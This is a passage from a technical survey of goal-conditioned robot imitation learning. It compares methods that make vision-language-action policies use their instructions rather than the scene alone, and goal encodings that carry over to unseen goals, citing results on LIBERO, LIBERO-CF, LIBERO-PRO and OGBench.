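A good encoder can, however, reduce the number of demonstrations that a second goal requires. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a new policy for each task from 2 to 10 demonstrations in their standard tests, and got their best results when the encoder had already been trained on the task. A laboratory that has only plate demonstrations but expects to add the sink as a goal could use CIVIL with a marker on the sink from the start. The encoder would then have to represent the sink's position even though no demonstration used the sink, and later sink demonstrations would only have to teach the policy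 when to go there.

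## Robot policies that take the task from the scene instead of the instruction

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) receive their goal as a written instruction. Most start from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text what words such as "carrot" and "sink" refer to. They may still ignore the instruction, because in many robot datasets the task can be predicted from the scene alone, as it could from the wallpaper in the ten kitchens.

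### Training without instructions

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how well a vision-language-action model performs if it never receives an instruction. They trained the model on simulated recordings of a humanoid robot handling objects on a table, then ran 50 trials on each of 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

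They repeated the comparison on the four suites of LIBERO.

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that performed one of them at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

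These results show that most of the scenes reveal the task, but not that a VLA trained with instructions ignores them, since following the instructions would fit the data equally well. A third experiment used real recordings from BridgeData V2 and another large dataset. The model trained without instructions reached a final training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 when instructions were included. It then failed almost every trial in SimplerEnv, a simulated test for policies trained on real robots. Lian and colleagues count this as further evidence of a shortcut. It could equally mean that the policy needed the instruction, since Walke and colleagues recorded many tasks in each BridgeData V2 scene to make the instruction necessary.

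Xu and colleagues estimated how well an image reveals the instruction. They trained a classifier to identify the instruction from one randomly chosen frame, and used its remaining uncertainty as an estimate of H(g|o), the upper limit on the information the goal can add about the action. The estimate was practically zero (1.6 × 10⁻⁹) for ten LIBERO tasks with different objects, and 0.072 for their own simulated pick-and-place dataset with 75 instructions. Even 0.072 looks low, because each scene in that dataset contains four possible target objects, so an image from before the arm moves should leave 2 bits of uncertainty. Either most frames already show where the arm is heading, or the classifier memorised which frame belonged to which recording.

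### A different request in a familiar scene

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs trained with instructions. They first removed the instruction at test time. They then built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that give a new but feasible instruction in a familiar LIBERO scene. In some tasks, the target is an object that was only part of the background in training, and in others it is an object absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers counted how often the robot did the requested task and how often it did the task paired with that scene in training.

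The table covers π0, its successor π0.5, which trained on a wider mix of data, and OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source VLA.

| Policy | LIBERO, usual instruction | LIBERO, no instruction | LIBERO-CF: did the requested task | LIBERO-CF: did the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |

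The low scores on the requested tasks may only mean that the robot lacks the skill. The last column is better evidence that the policy takes the task from the scene, because the robot did the original task when nobody had asked for it.

In 15 of the scenes, Fang and colleagues also removed the original target and kept the new instruction. Averaged over the three policies, success on the requested task rose from 20% to 40%. Some of the failures therefore happened because the familiar object drew the policies away from the requested task, not because they lacked the skill, although an emptier table also makes most tasks easier.

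Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran π0.5 on three of the four groups of LIBERO-CF tasks in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, and each success rate was within half a percentage point of the original.

The instruction had some influence. When it was left blank, π0.5 lost almost half of its successes on LIBERO and π0 lost four fifths, though part of the drop may be only because a blank instruction is unfamiliar input.

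### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, works on a VLA that has already finished training. Each time the robot needs new actions, the method takes three steps:

1. Predict the actions from the image and the instruction (a_with).
2. Predict them again from the image alone (a_without).
3. Treat the difference as the effect of the instruction, and multiply it by a number ω:

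a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

When ω is 1, this is the VLA's ordinary action. The researchers set ω to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the image.

Suppose that, given only the image, the VLA would move the hand 4 centimetres right, towards the plate. Given the instruction "put the carrot in the sink" as well, it moves the hand only 1 centimetre right, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 centimetres left. At ω = 1.5 the shift becomes 4.5 centimetres, and the hand moves half a centimetre left, towards the sink. If the VLA ignored the instruction, the shift would be zero and no value of ω would help.

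The prediction without an instruction can come from the same VLA or from a second model trained only on images and actions. On LIBERO-CF, using the same VLA raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% and cut completion of the original task from 60.9% to 43.5%. Using a second model raised success to 21.7% and cut completion of the original task to 36.2%. With OpenVLA-OFT, using a second model cut completion of the original task from 78.6% to 41.0%, but success on the requested task reached only 2.1%, because stopping a policy from doing the familiar task doesn't teach it another one.

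Neither version needs new demonstrations. The first raises the time per prediction from 80 to 127 milliseconds. The second takes 133 milliseconds, nearly doubles memory use to 16.5 gigabytes, and on LIBERO requires about three hours of extra training on eight H100 processors. When Zhang and colleagues reran the first version, they found that it lowered success on ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

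Image generators use a similar kind of guidance, and their developers usually hide the prompt in a random share of the training examples to make it work. Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, and its success on one group of LIBERO-CF tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. In 86.5% of trials it did the original task instead. Hiding the instruction in some examples had apparently trained the policy to act without using it.

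On a real robot arm, they compared guidance with adding a few more demonstrations. In each of two scenes, they trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and on zero, one or two demonstrations of each of two other tasks. The table combines the results for the four other tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each other task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
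| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The first row is close to a single goal per scene, and π0.5 nearly always failed on other goals there. Guidance helped with only one of the four tasks, putting a cup on a plate. Two demonstrations of each task helped more than guidance alone, and combining them worked best. π0.5 had already learned from many goals elsewhere, so this doesn't test single-goal training from scratch.

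### Splitting the policy with Bayes' rule

Two other methods change the training instead. Both start from Bayes' rule, which splits a policy into what people usually do in a scene and how well an action fits the instruction:

π(a | o, g) = p(a | o) · p(g | o, a) / p(g | o)

Suppose that 90% of the recordings in a kitchen take the carrot to the plate and 10% take it to the sink. The instruction "put the carrot in the sink" has a probability of 0.95 given a movement to the sink and 0.05 given a movement to the plate. Multiplying these by how often each movement occurs gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for the sink and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the plate, so the policy chooses the sink 68% of the time. If every recording had the same instruction, the probability of the instruction given the scene and the action, p(g | o, a), would be 1 for every action, and the policy would choose each action as often as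 people do in the recordings.

BayesVLA, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, trains the two factors one after the other. It also treats the movement before the gripper touches an object separately from the movement afterwards:

1. AnyGrasp, an existing model, proposes grasps for the objects in view without receiving an instruction.
2. A small network scores the proposals against the instruction, and the robot carries out one that fits.
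3. For the movement after the grasp, a diffusion model learns from half of the recordings, again without instructions.
4. The researchers then freeze most of that model, add layers that read the instruction, and train those layers on the other half.

In LIBERO-Object scenes where the instruction named a different object, BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of trials and π0.5 in 1%. On the researchers' own pick-and-place tasks with unseen objects, BayesVLA succeeded in 56% and π0.5 in 38%. Much of this lead comes from the grasping model, AnyGrasp, because a version of BayesVLA without the separate grasping phase did slightly worse than π0.5. The π0.5 baseline may also have been weak, since it reached 70% when the same group tested it on these tasks for a later paper. BayesVLA needs no additional image-and-text data, but it needs AnyGrasp and two rounds of training, of 400,000 and 200,000 steps.

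LangForce, which Lian and colleagues published in January 2026, trains both factors at once. It adds 64 learned tokens to the VLA's input, and only these tokens pass information on to the part of the network that generates actions. Each token can read only what comes before it, so its place in the sequence determines what it contains. Training uses two orders:

- Image, tokens, instruction. The tokens depend on the image alone, and the policy learns p(a | o).
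- Image, instruction, tokens. The tokens depend on both, and the policy learns π(a | o, g).

A further term in the loss should reward actions that carry information about the instruction:

log π(a | o, g) − log p(a | o) = log p(g | o, a) − log p(g | o)

Averaged over the data, this is the conditional mutual information I(a;g|o). LangForce estimates log p(g | o, a) from how well the model predicts the instruction after reading the image and the tokens in the first order. But in that order the tokens are computed from the image alone, so they can't carry more information about the instruction than the image does, and the term can't measure what the action adds.

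The method still raised success on four SimplerEnv tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%, though the extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 percentage points of the gain. Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 71 to 97 of 120 trials in a real test with four vegetables. The method may help because practice at predicting instructions protects the underlying model's language ability. Lian and colleagues found that their model could still solve a written mathematics problem after robot training, while the baseline produced gibberish. Training takes somewhat more computation because the network processes both orders, but the finished robot uses only the second and is no slower.

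### Movement first, instructions second

APT, which Xu and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the two stages of BayesVLA but drops the grasping model. In the first stage, the vision-language model stays frozen and a ten-layer action network learns from images and actions, with the instruction masked. In the second, the researchers insert a new layer after each of the ten, remove the mask and train the action network on the instructions too. In the best version, they train the vision-language model along with it. Every layer after the first receives features from the vision-language model through a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets their weight.

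APT needs no new labels, but its pretraining takes 200,000 steps on about two million real and simulated trajectories. The two stages still helped when the model was trained only on the task's own data, though much less with unseen objects. APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials on a real arm with unseen objects, containers and surroundings, and π0.5 succeeded in 16.

Two tests in LIBERO-PRO, another variant of LIBERO, compare these methods on separate abilities. One swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, and the other keeps the scene but asks for a different object. A policy that only replays a movement from training fails both. Xu and colleagues ran the tests for their June paper, and Zhang and colleagues ran them again for their November paper. The table shows success averaged over the three suites that both groups used. For APT, it shows the better of the two versions in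 the June paper.

| Policy | Object moved, June | Different object requested, June | Object moved, November | Different object requested, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25% | 1% | 32% | 30% |
| LangForce | 8% | 23% | not tested | not tested |
| APT | 32% | 33% | 19% | 31% |

In the June tests, LangForce did better than π0.5 on new requests and worse when objects had moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies too heavily on the instruction and too little on the image. APT beat π0.5 on both tests in June, but in the November results π0.5 nearly matched APT on new requests and was well ahead when objects had moved. π0.5's score on new requests rose from 1% in the June paper to 30% in the November paper, a change almost as large as the whole gain reported for APT in June. The two groups may have used different fine-tuned copies of π0.5 or run the benchmark differently.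 Until someone explains the gap, a remedy's lead over a baseline in its own paper is weak evidence.

### Keeping only the part that the image doesn't predict

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, object that guidance like Fang and colleagues' can push a robot into movements unlike any it has learned. Their alternative, published in August 2026, builds on π0.5, which generates actions by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and size of the next change. CofactVLA predicts one velocity with the instruction, v, and one without it, u. It finds the part of v at right angles to u and adds it again with a weight γ of 2:

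v⊥ = v − (v · u / u · u) u

v_new = v + γ · v⊥

Suppose u is 4 to the right, and v is 3 to the right and 1 forward. Then v⊥ is 1 forward, and the new velocity is 3 to the right and 3 forward. The movement to the right, which may come from the shortcut, stays at 3 and only becomes a smaller share of the total. If the instruction only slows or reverses the movement that the image suggests, v and u lie on one line, so v⊥ is zero and the method changes nothing. Counterfactual action guidance would still change the velocity in that case.

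A second component finds directions in which the network's internal features vary more without the instruction than with it. It treats these directions as visual bias and reduces the features' components along them by 15%.

The researchers trained a real arm on four tasks, with about 100 demonstrations and 100 trials per task. CofactVLA succeeded in 90.8% of trials and π0.5 in 71.0%. In changed surroundings, such as an unfamiliar checked background, their success rates were 75.8% and 23.5%. This large gain is mainly in handling a new appearance, because the robot still did the tasks it had trained on.

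The simulated results are weaker evidence about whether the policy uses the instruction. CofactVLA raised success on LIBERO from 97.0% to 98.5%, but three of the four suites hardly require an instruction. On LIBERO-Plus, a variant with altered scenes, it scored 69.1%, but the comparison omits π0.5. For altered layouts alone, CofactVLA scored 70.2%, whereas π0.5 scored 85.8% in the tests for *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. The method needs no extra demonstrations, but each prediction requires a second branch without the instruction, which CofactVLA computes in the same pass through the network.

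### When the instruction retrieves an old movement

The remedies so far assume that the instruction has too little influence. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite fault. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

The researchers first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. Either the scene or the instruction could have caused this, so the researchers next kept the scene and requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the location for the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object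 had been in its own training task.

A policy of the second kind does use its goal input, but only to select a location learned in training. If the carrot lies in the same spot in every recording of "pick up the carrot", the policy can fit the data from the instruction alone, without finding the carrot in the image. It would still pass a test that changes only the goal, because its action changes with the instruction. Ghugare and colleagues' agents learned a similar rule when the goal alone predicted the right move.

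π0.5 could still find the object. After someone moves an object, the network's attention from the object's name shifts to the new position, as it does in the vision-language model that π0.5 grew out of. To learn why the arm went elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. On one, the part of the network that processes the image reads the instruction, and the action part then reads the image. On the other, the action part reads the instruction directly. The table uses a stricter count, which leaves out cases where the moved object happened to stand in another task's usual place.

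| Route blocked | Trials in which π0.5 reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

π0.5 still reached the objects in 199 of 200 trials when they were in their usual places and the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in this arrangement, so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

The proposed correction, pathway-separated guidance, strengthens one route and weakens the other. Let v_image be the change in the predicted velocity that comes from letting the image part read the object names, and v_direct the change that comes from the direct route. Then

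v_new = v + 5 · v_image − v_direct

For moved objects in the LIBERO-Object scenes, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. For different requests across three suites, success rose from 29.6% to 34.3%, while success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method requires no training, but the action network makes three predictions per step instead of one. It also depends on the policy locating the object. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the attention showed little preference for the right object, and the correction had no effect.

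Counterfactual action guidance amplifies both routes, so it can make this fault worse. With guidance, π0.5 reached a moved tin of alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21 without it. In most of the other trials, it closed the gripper on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

### When a wrong choice matters

Mistaking one object for another does harm only when the action depends on which object it is. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) split a pick-and-place task into stages to find those moments. They trained ACT, an imitation policy that receives images but no instruction, on 100 simulated demonstrations without clutter. It succeeded more than 98% of the time in uncluttered scenes. They then added objects or containers that resembled the right ones.

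| Added to the scene | Picked up the right object | Placed it correctly, once picked up and lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the same colour | 39.2% | 95.5% |
| Two containers of the same shape | 97.5% | 33.9% |

Similar containers barely hurt performance until the robot had grasped the object. A robot that had picked the right object usually placed it correctly, so the movements themselves remained sound.

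In one of Fang and colleagues' real scenes, all three tasks began with the same cup. π0.5 usually picked it up but sometimes put it in the wrong place, and its success on the less familiar tasks stayed low. Tests that record only which object the gripper touches first miss mistakes about the destination.

ACT succeeded in only 14.0% of trials when the scene contained both kinds of lookalike and the positions of the object and container varied. Pasting lookalikes into the training images raised this to 64.0%. A fuller version, which also trained the network to attend to whichever item mattered at that stage and gave the policy a cropped picture of it, reached 88.5%. On a real arm, plain ACT failed all 20 trials, while the fuller version succeeded in 12. The fuller version has an unfair advantage because the crops show the policy which item is the right one, and someone has to mark that item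 by hand before a real robot can use them.

The policy trained only with pasted lookalikes had features that barely changed when lookalikes appeared, the smallest change of any policy. But this robustness to irrelevant objects didn't guarantee that the encoder kept the relevant positions. The features held less information about where the container was, and the policy placed the object correctly in 66.3% of cases, against 100% for the fuller version.

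Chavan and colleagues also ran a small test with π0.5, in which the condition of a medical instrument determined which container it belonged in. The policy had trained with a visual cue, and it succeeded in every trial when the cue was present. Without the cue it succeeded in 20 of 25 trials, and all five failures occurred at the choice of container.

### GPT-6 Astra on LIBERO-Plus

Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 99.6% on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks through prompting alone, without robot-specific training. Policies trained on LIBERO demonstrations had scored lower on the full benchmark, with 71.6% for APT and 69.1% for CofactVLA. The selected tasks may be easier than the full set.

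LIBERO-Plus changes seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the image. As Xu and colleagues point out in the APT paper, none of these alters what the robot should do. The benchmark therefore tests new starting conditions and appearances, not unseen goals. Where the scene reveals the task, a policy could score well without using the instruction. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that the selected tasks can be solved almost without error despite the changes, but it doesn't show whether the model can follow a different request in the same scene.

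GPT-6 Astra didn't learn these tasks by copying the benchmark's demonstrations, so its score doesn't show whether a policy that did would use the instruction or find an object that has moved. The evidence on those questions still comes from cloned policies such as π0.5, which succeeded in at most 30% of trials when the LIBERO-PRO tests changed the requested object. Running GPT-6 Astra on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-CF could help explain such failures. If it also did well there, that would show that the images and instructions contain enough information for the requested tasks, and researchers could look for the cause in how the cloned policies are trained.

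## Goal representations that carry over to unseen goals

A policy that uses its goal input can still fail when the goal is new. If goals are labels, for example, the label for the sink activates an input that never varied in training. The new goal's encoding has to resemble the encodings of goals the policy has already learned to act on. Some encodings guarantee this by design, such as a mask that highlights the target's pixels, which looks much the same whether the target is a plate or a sink. Other encodings, such as learned features of a goal image, can acquire this resemblance only from data with varied goals.

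### Giving the robot the distance to the goal

The robot on the rail shows how much the encoding can matter. As before, the goal is 5 in every demonstration and one background pixel always has a brightness of 10. Suppose the software subtracts the robot's position from the goal and gives the policy only the difference and the pixel:

a = w_d·(g − s) + w_p·p + b

The difference between the goal and the robot's position changes as the robot moves, even though the goal is fixed. A policy fits the demonstrations only if w_d = 1 and 10w_p + b = 0, and gradient descent started from zero ends with w_p = b = 0. The robot then goes to any goal the user gives it, although every demonstration had the same destination.

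This stops working if the policy also receives its position as a separate input. It can then predict the expert's action from the position alone, so the data no longer determine w_d.

| What the policy receives, besides the pixel | Destination when the user asks for 2 | Destination when the user asks for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Position and goal | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Position and difference | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Difference only | 2 | 8 |

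The subtraction works because its designer already knew that only the distance to the goal matters, and because the policy has no other way to locate the target. The subtraction also gives the goal input many values, so the encoded dataset is no longer strictly single-goal.

### Marking the target with a mask

For images, which have no coordinates to subtract, a mask can serve a similar purpose. The mask is an image with ones where the target is and zeros everywhere else. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds it to the camera image as a fourth channel and recomputes it at every step. The camera is near the robot's hand, so the mask grows as the hand approaches the target.

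They trained two simulated arms to reach for objects on a table. Each training episode used three to five objects from a pool of 15, and any of them could be the target. Five other objects appeared only in testing. The policies reached 99.9% of both the training objects and the new ones. Policies given the target's exact 3D position instead did almost as well, while those given a label, features of a text description or a close-up photograph learned poorly.

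These policies were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on distance to the target, so the result doesn't show that a cloned policy would do as well. The task also only required bringing the hand within 10 centimetres of the object. Although the objects were new, the mask turned every goal into the same task of reaching the highlighted region.

The simulator knew where every object was, but a real robot needs a detector to draw the mask. In *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks*, an earlier version of the study, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation-trained policy on a real arm with masks from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. The arm came within 15 centimetres of the target in 96% of trials with training objects and 92% with each of two sets of new objects, a difference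 of one trial out of 25. But when another arm learned from scratch in the real world, Grounding DINO's false detections gave it rewards in the wrong places, and it failed to reach the targets. It learned the task with a different detector, Detic.

*Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025), which also used reinforcement learning, gives the clearest comparison of masks with goal photographs. With a photograph as the goal, grasping success fell from 62% on training objects to 28% on new ones, whereas with a mask it was 89% on training objects and about 90% on new ones.

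Masks would only partly solve the problem for a policy cloned from single-goal data. If the target is always the same plate, the policy can find the plate in the colour image and ignore the mask, just as the rail robot could use its position instead of the difference. Shahriar and colleagues' policies needed the mask because several possible targets were on the table. Leaving out the colour image would prevent this shortcut, but it would also hide obstacles. A mask also indicates only where to act, so a policy trained to put a carrot on a marked plate might put it in a marked sink, but it would not have learned to open a marked drawer.

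### Demonstrations with a single chair

*Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) comes close to this case. It describes a mobile robot that learned by imitation to make the final approach to an object, using camera recordings of just one example of that kind of object. A segmentation model picks the object out of the image. In tests across ten scenes, each with a chair the robot had never encountered, it succeeded in 75% of trials on average, but it failed every trial in one dimly lit scene. Poor segmentation was the main cause of failure, and even in failed trials the robot generally moved towards the right object.

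Training on a single object was therefore enough for the policy to handle others of the same kind. However, the robot was always asked to approach a chair, so it could pass the test without using the goal. The result is better evidence of generalisation to new appearances than to new goals.

A cloned policy can also learn to predict the target's mask itself. *Attacca* (2026) points out that behaviour cloning gives a policy no direct feedback about whether the target is in view, or where. Its method adds a mask predictor to the network, which takes the goal and the current image as input and is trained on correct masks. The predictor must then handle unseen goals, and it can learn to match goals to objects only if its training masks cover varied targets.

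### Splitting the goal image into objects

Object-based features can break a new goal into familiar parts, as well as help against distractors. *EC-Diffuser* (Qi, Haramati and colleagues, 2024) clones a policy that pushes coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. An encoder first learns, without labels, to reconstruct each image from 24 "particles", each with a position, a size and a short description of what is there. The researchers then freeze the encoder, discard the part that represents the background, and use the same encoder for the goal image.

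The policy is a transformer, a network in which every particle can use information from every other particle. It handles all the cubes with the same weights and doesn't depend on their order, so what it learns about pushing one cube can apply to the rest. A diffusion process generates both the next actions and the future particles, starting from noise.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning provided the demonstrations, 2,000 for each number of cubes. On three cubes, the policy succeeded in 89% of trials. The same network succeeded in under 1% when given ordinary image features instead of particles, and in 92% when given the exact positions of the cubes.

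Qi and colleagues tested new combinations by training a larger version on three cubes, with colours drawn at random from six, and then adding more cubes.

| Cubes in the test | Cubes that reached their goals | Trials in which every cube did |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 89% | 83% |
| 4 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 6 | 71% | 24% |

Goal images with six cubes were new to the policy, but moving each cube to its goal was a familiar task. The encoder had already trained on images of six cubes. Object features alone don't explain the result, because with six cubes, a policy that used the same particles but didn't generate future particles alongside actions brought only 12% of the cubes to their goals. The original policy also handled new colours, stars and rectangular blocks with little or no loss in performance. It did much worse with T-shaped blocks, which move differently when pushed.

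With single-goal data, this design might learn more from the demonstrations than an ordinary encoder would. Suppose every recording ends with the red cube on the left, the green one in the middle and the blue one on the right. A network that treats all cubes alike then has three target positions to learn from instead of one. But the colour predicts the position perfectly, so the policy could learn "red goes left" and ignore the goal image. Shuffling the colours between recordings would prevent this, but the goal would no longer be constant.

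### Learning the change instead of the goal

The subtraction on the rail was written by hand. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn something similar from images. Bisimulation, an older idea, treats two states as equivalent if the same actions earn the same rewards in both and lead to equivalent states. The paper applies it to state-goal pairs, so that closing a red drawer and closing a blue one can count as the same task.

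One encoder, c, represents such pairs, and another, φ, represents single images. Training encourages them to satisfy

φ(g) − φ(o) = c(o, g)

A user can then specify a task by example, without a goal image of the current scene. For instance, if o₁ and g₁ show a drawer in another scene before and after someone closed it, φ(o) + c(o₁, g₁) should be close to the features of the current scene with its own drawer closed.

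In simulation, a robot had to close or open a drawer or press a button after receiving an example from a scene with different colours and positions. It succeeded in 40% of trials, against 13% for a policy trained directly on pixels and 28% for the best alternative encoder. With video playing in the background, it succeeded in 30%, against 12% for the pixel-trained policy. When the robot received an ordinary goal image, the method was no longer clearly ahead. It reached 44% on the drawer-and-button task, while a standard autoencoder reached 52%.

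The goal images in this test showed familiar kinds of change in new scenes. The policy learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data with rewards. From demonstrations of only one change, such as closing drawers, the method might learn that the drawer's colour is irrelevant, but it would have no examples from which to learn a code for opening one.

### Similar features for states that follow one another

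Lawson and colleagues address new state–goal pairs within behaviour cloning, without rewards. Suppose one recording shows a carrot being moved from the counter to a bowl, and another shows it being moved from the bowl to the sink. No recording shows it going from the counter to the sink. But if the encoder gives "carrot in the sink" features close to those of "carrot in the bowl", the policy will first move the carrot to the bowl when asked to put it in the sink, and the training data covers the rest of the route.

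Their method, BYOL-γ, encourages this similarity by training the encoder to predict the future. It adds a second loss to GCBC:

1. Choose a frame from a recording, and choose how many steps k to look ahead. The probability of k is (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), where γ is between 0 and 1.
2. Encode both frames with φ.
3. Predict the later frame's features from the earlier frame's features and action, using a small network. A second network predicts in the other direction.
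4. Adjust the encoder and the predictors to reduce the error, while treating the features they are aiming for as fixed.

The total loss is L_GCBC + α·L_pred, where α sets the weight of the prediction loss. If the encoder were trained on prediction alone, it could make the task trivial by giving every image the same features. The cloning loss prevents this because such features would be useless for choosing actions.

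The sampling rule in the first step connects the method to the successor representation, a table M of how often each state is likely to follow another:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ]

The sum starts at t = 0, and the indicator 1(…) is one when the robot is in s′ and zero otherwise. Earlier visits get more weight. At γ = 0.5, multiplying by 1 − γ gives the next state a weight of one half, the one after it a quarter, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in step 1, so predicting the sampled frame's features amounts to predicting an average of features over future states, with the weights in M.

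Lawson and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and a linear encoder and predictor, this training approximates the whole table:

(1 − γ)M ≈ Φ Ψ Φᵀ

Φ contains the features of every state, and Ψ is the predictor. The proof also assumes that every state is equally common and that the robot is as likely to move from one state to another as it is to move back. Demonstrations that move toward a goal violate the second assumption, so the theorem explains the idea but doesn't guarantee the result for real recordings.

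They tested it on OGBench, a simulated benchmark. In its maze tasks, each recording covers at most four cells and the test routes are longer, so the policy has to combine recordings, which is known as stitching. On five tasks with lists of numbers as input, average success rose from 21% with plain GCBC to 33%. On three tasks with images, it rose only from 34% to 37%. Predicting just the next frame lost most of the benefit, so the method needs to predict further ahead. In the largest maze, no method reached the most distant goals.

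The small gain with images is the net result of two opposite effects. Plain GCBC stacks the current and goal images before processing them, but BYOL-γ has to encode them separately so that each has its own features. Lawson and colleagues also tried separate encoding without the extra loss.

| Image-based task | GCBC, images stacked | GCBC, images encoded separately | BYOL-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 67% | 37% | 68% |
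| Large maze | 24% | 4% | 26% |
| Tabletop with several objects | 12% | 10% | 17% |

Separate encoding greatly reduced performance in the mazes, and the prediction loss did little more than make up for that drop. The researchers also chose the best of four values of α for each task, which slightly favours their method.

The recordings covered the goal locations in the mazes, so these results concern new pairs of start and goal, not unseen goals. BYOL-γ can connect the sink to the bowl only if some recording goes from one to the other. If every recording ends at the plate, training does not determine where the features of a carrot in the sink should lie.

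### Describing a goal by its distance from everything else

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) replaces the goal with a list of the smallest number of steps needed to reach it from every possible state. Suppose the carrot can be on the counter, in the gripper, on the plate or in the sink, and each grasp or placement takes one step. With the states listed in that order, the plate goal becomes (2, 1, 0, 2) and the sink goal becomes (2, 1, 2, 0). The best action leads to the state with the smallest number in the list, so the list contains all the policy needs to know about the goal.

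Real tasks have too many states to list. The practical method learns two encoders, ψ for states and φ for goals, so that their inner product estimates a value that falls with distance:

V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g)

The policy then receives φ(g). The method trains V with offline reinforcement learning, using rewards computed from the recordings. Some of the training goals come from other recordings, and it can add up distances across recordings, which the GCBC loss cannot do.

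On 13 OGBench tasks without images, this raised the success rate of a reinforcement-learning policy from 34% to 41%. It raised a cloned policy's success rate from 20% to 23%, about the same as the 22% reached with BYOL-γ's features. With images, Park and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning. Their method matched or beat the original goal images on five of seven tasks but scored zero on two button puzzles, where the original images gave 22% and 65%. Across all seven tasks, the original images averaged 38% and their method 30%. An ordinary policy that encoded the current and goal images separately also scored zero on both puzzles, so separate encoding seems to be the cause here too. Encoding the goal separately makes the encoding easier to reuse, but it prevents the policy from comparing the two images pixel by pixel.

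Most of these goals resembled states in the data. The closest test of unseen goals added random noise to the goals in three tasks, and the learned encoding was more robust to this noise than the original goals were. However, the encoding could not make up for a goal missing from the data. If the carrot never reaches the sink in any recording, the data contain no distances to the sink.

### A goal image from another kitchen

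A user may also supply a goal image with a different tablecloth. Suppose the recordings come from ten kitchens, and each recording stays in one kitchen. The successor representation is then zero between kitchens, because no frame from one ever leads to a frame from another. Under the assumptions of Lawson and colleagues' theorem, BYOL-γ keeps the strongest patterns in the successor representation, and the ten strongest only distinguish the kitchens. The tablecloth is one of the easiest things to predict about a later frame, so the method could make the encoder more sensitive to the background.

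Park and colleagues prove that their ideal representation ignores irrelevant differences between two images of the same goal, but the proof assumes a reward that treats both images as the same goal. Their practical method gives a reward only when the state matches the one chosen as the goal. A plate on another tablecloth therefore counts as a different goal, which no recording from this kitchen reaches.

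Bisimulation does connect the kitchens, since it compares rewards instead of images. Putting the carrot on the plate earns the same rewards in every kitchen, so it can have the same code in each. But the version that Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train compares only the rewards along the recorded route, not those that other actions would have earned. They acknowledge that the number of steps to the goal strongly affects which tasks count as similar. If the plate and the sink are the same number of steps away, this part of the training doesn't train the encoder to tell them apart.
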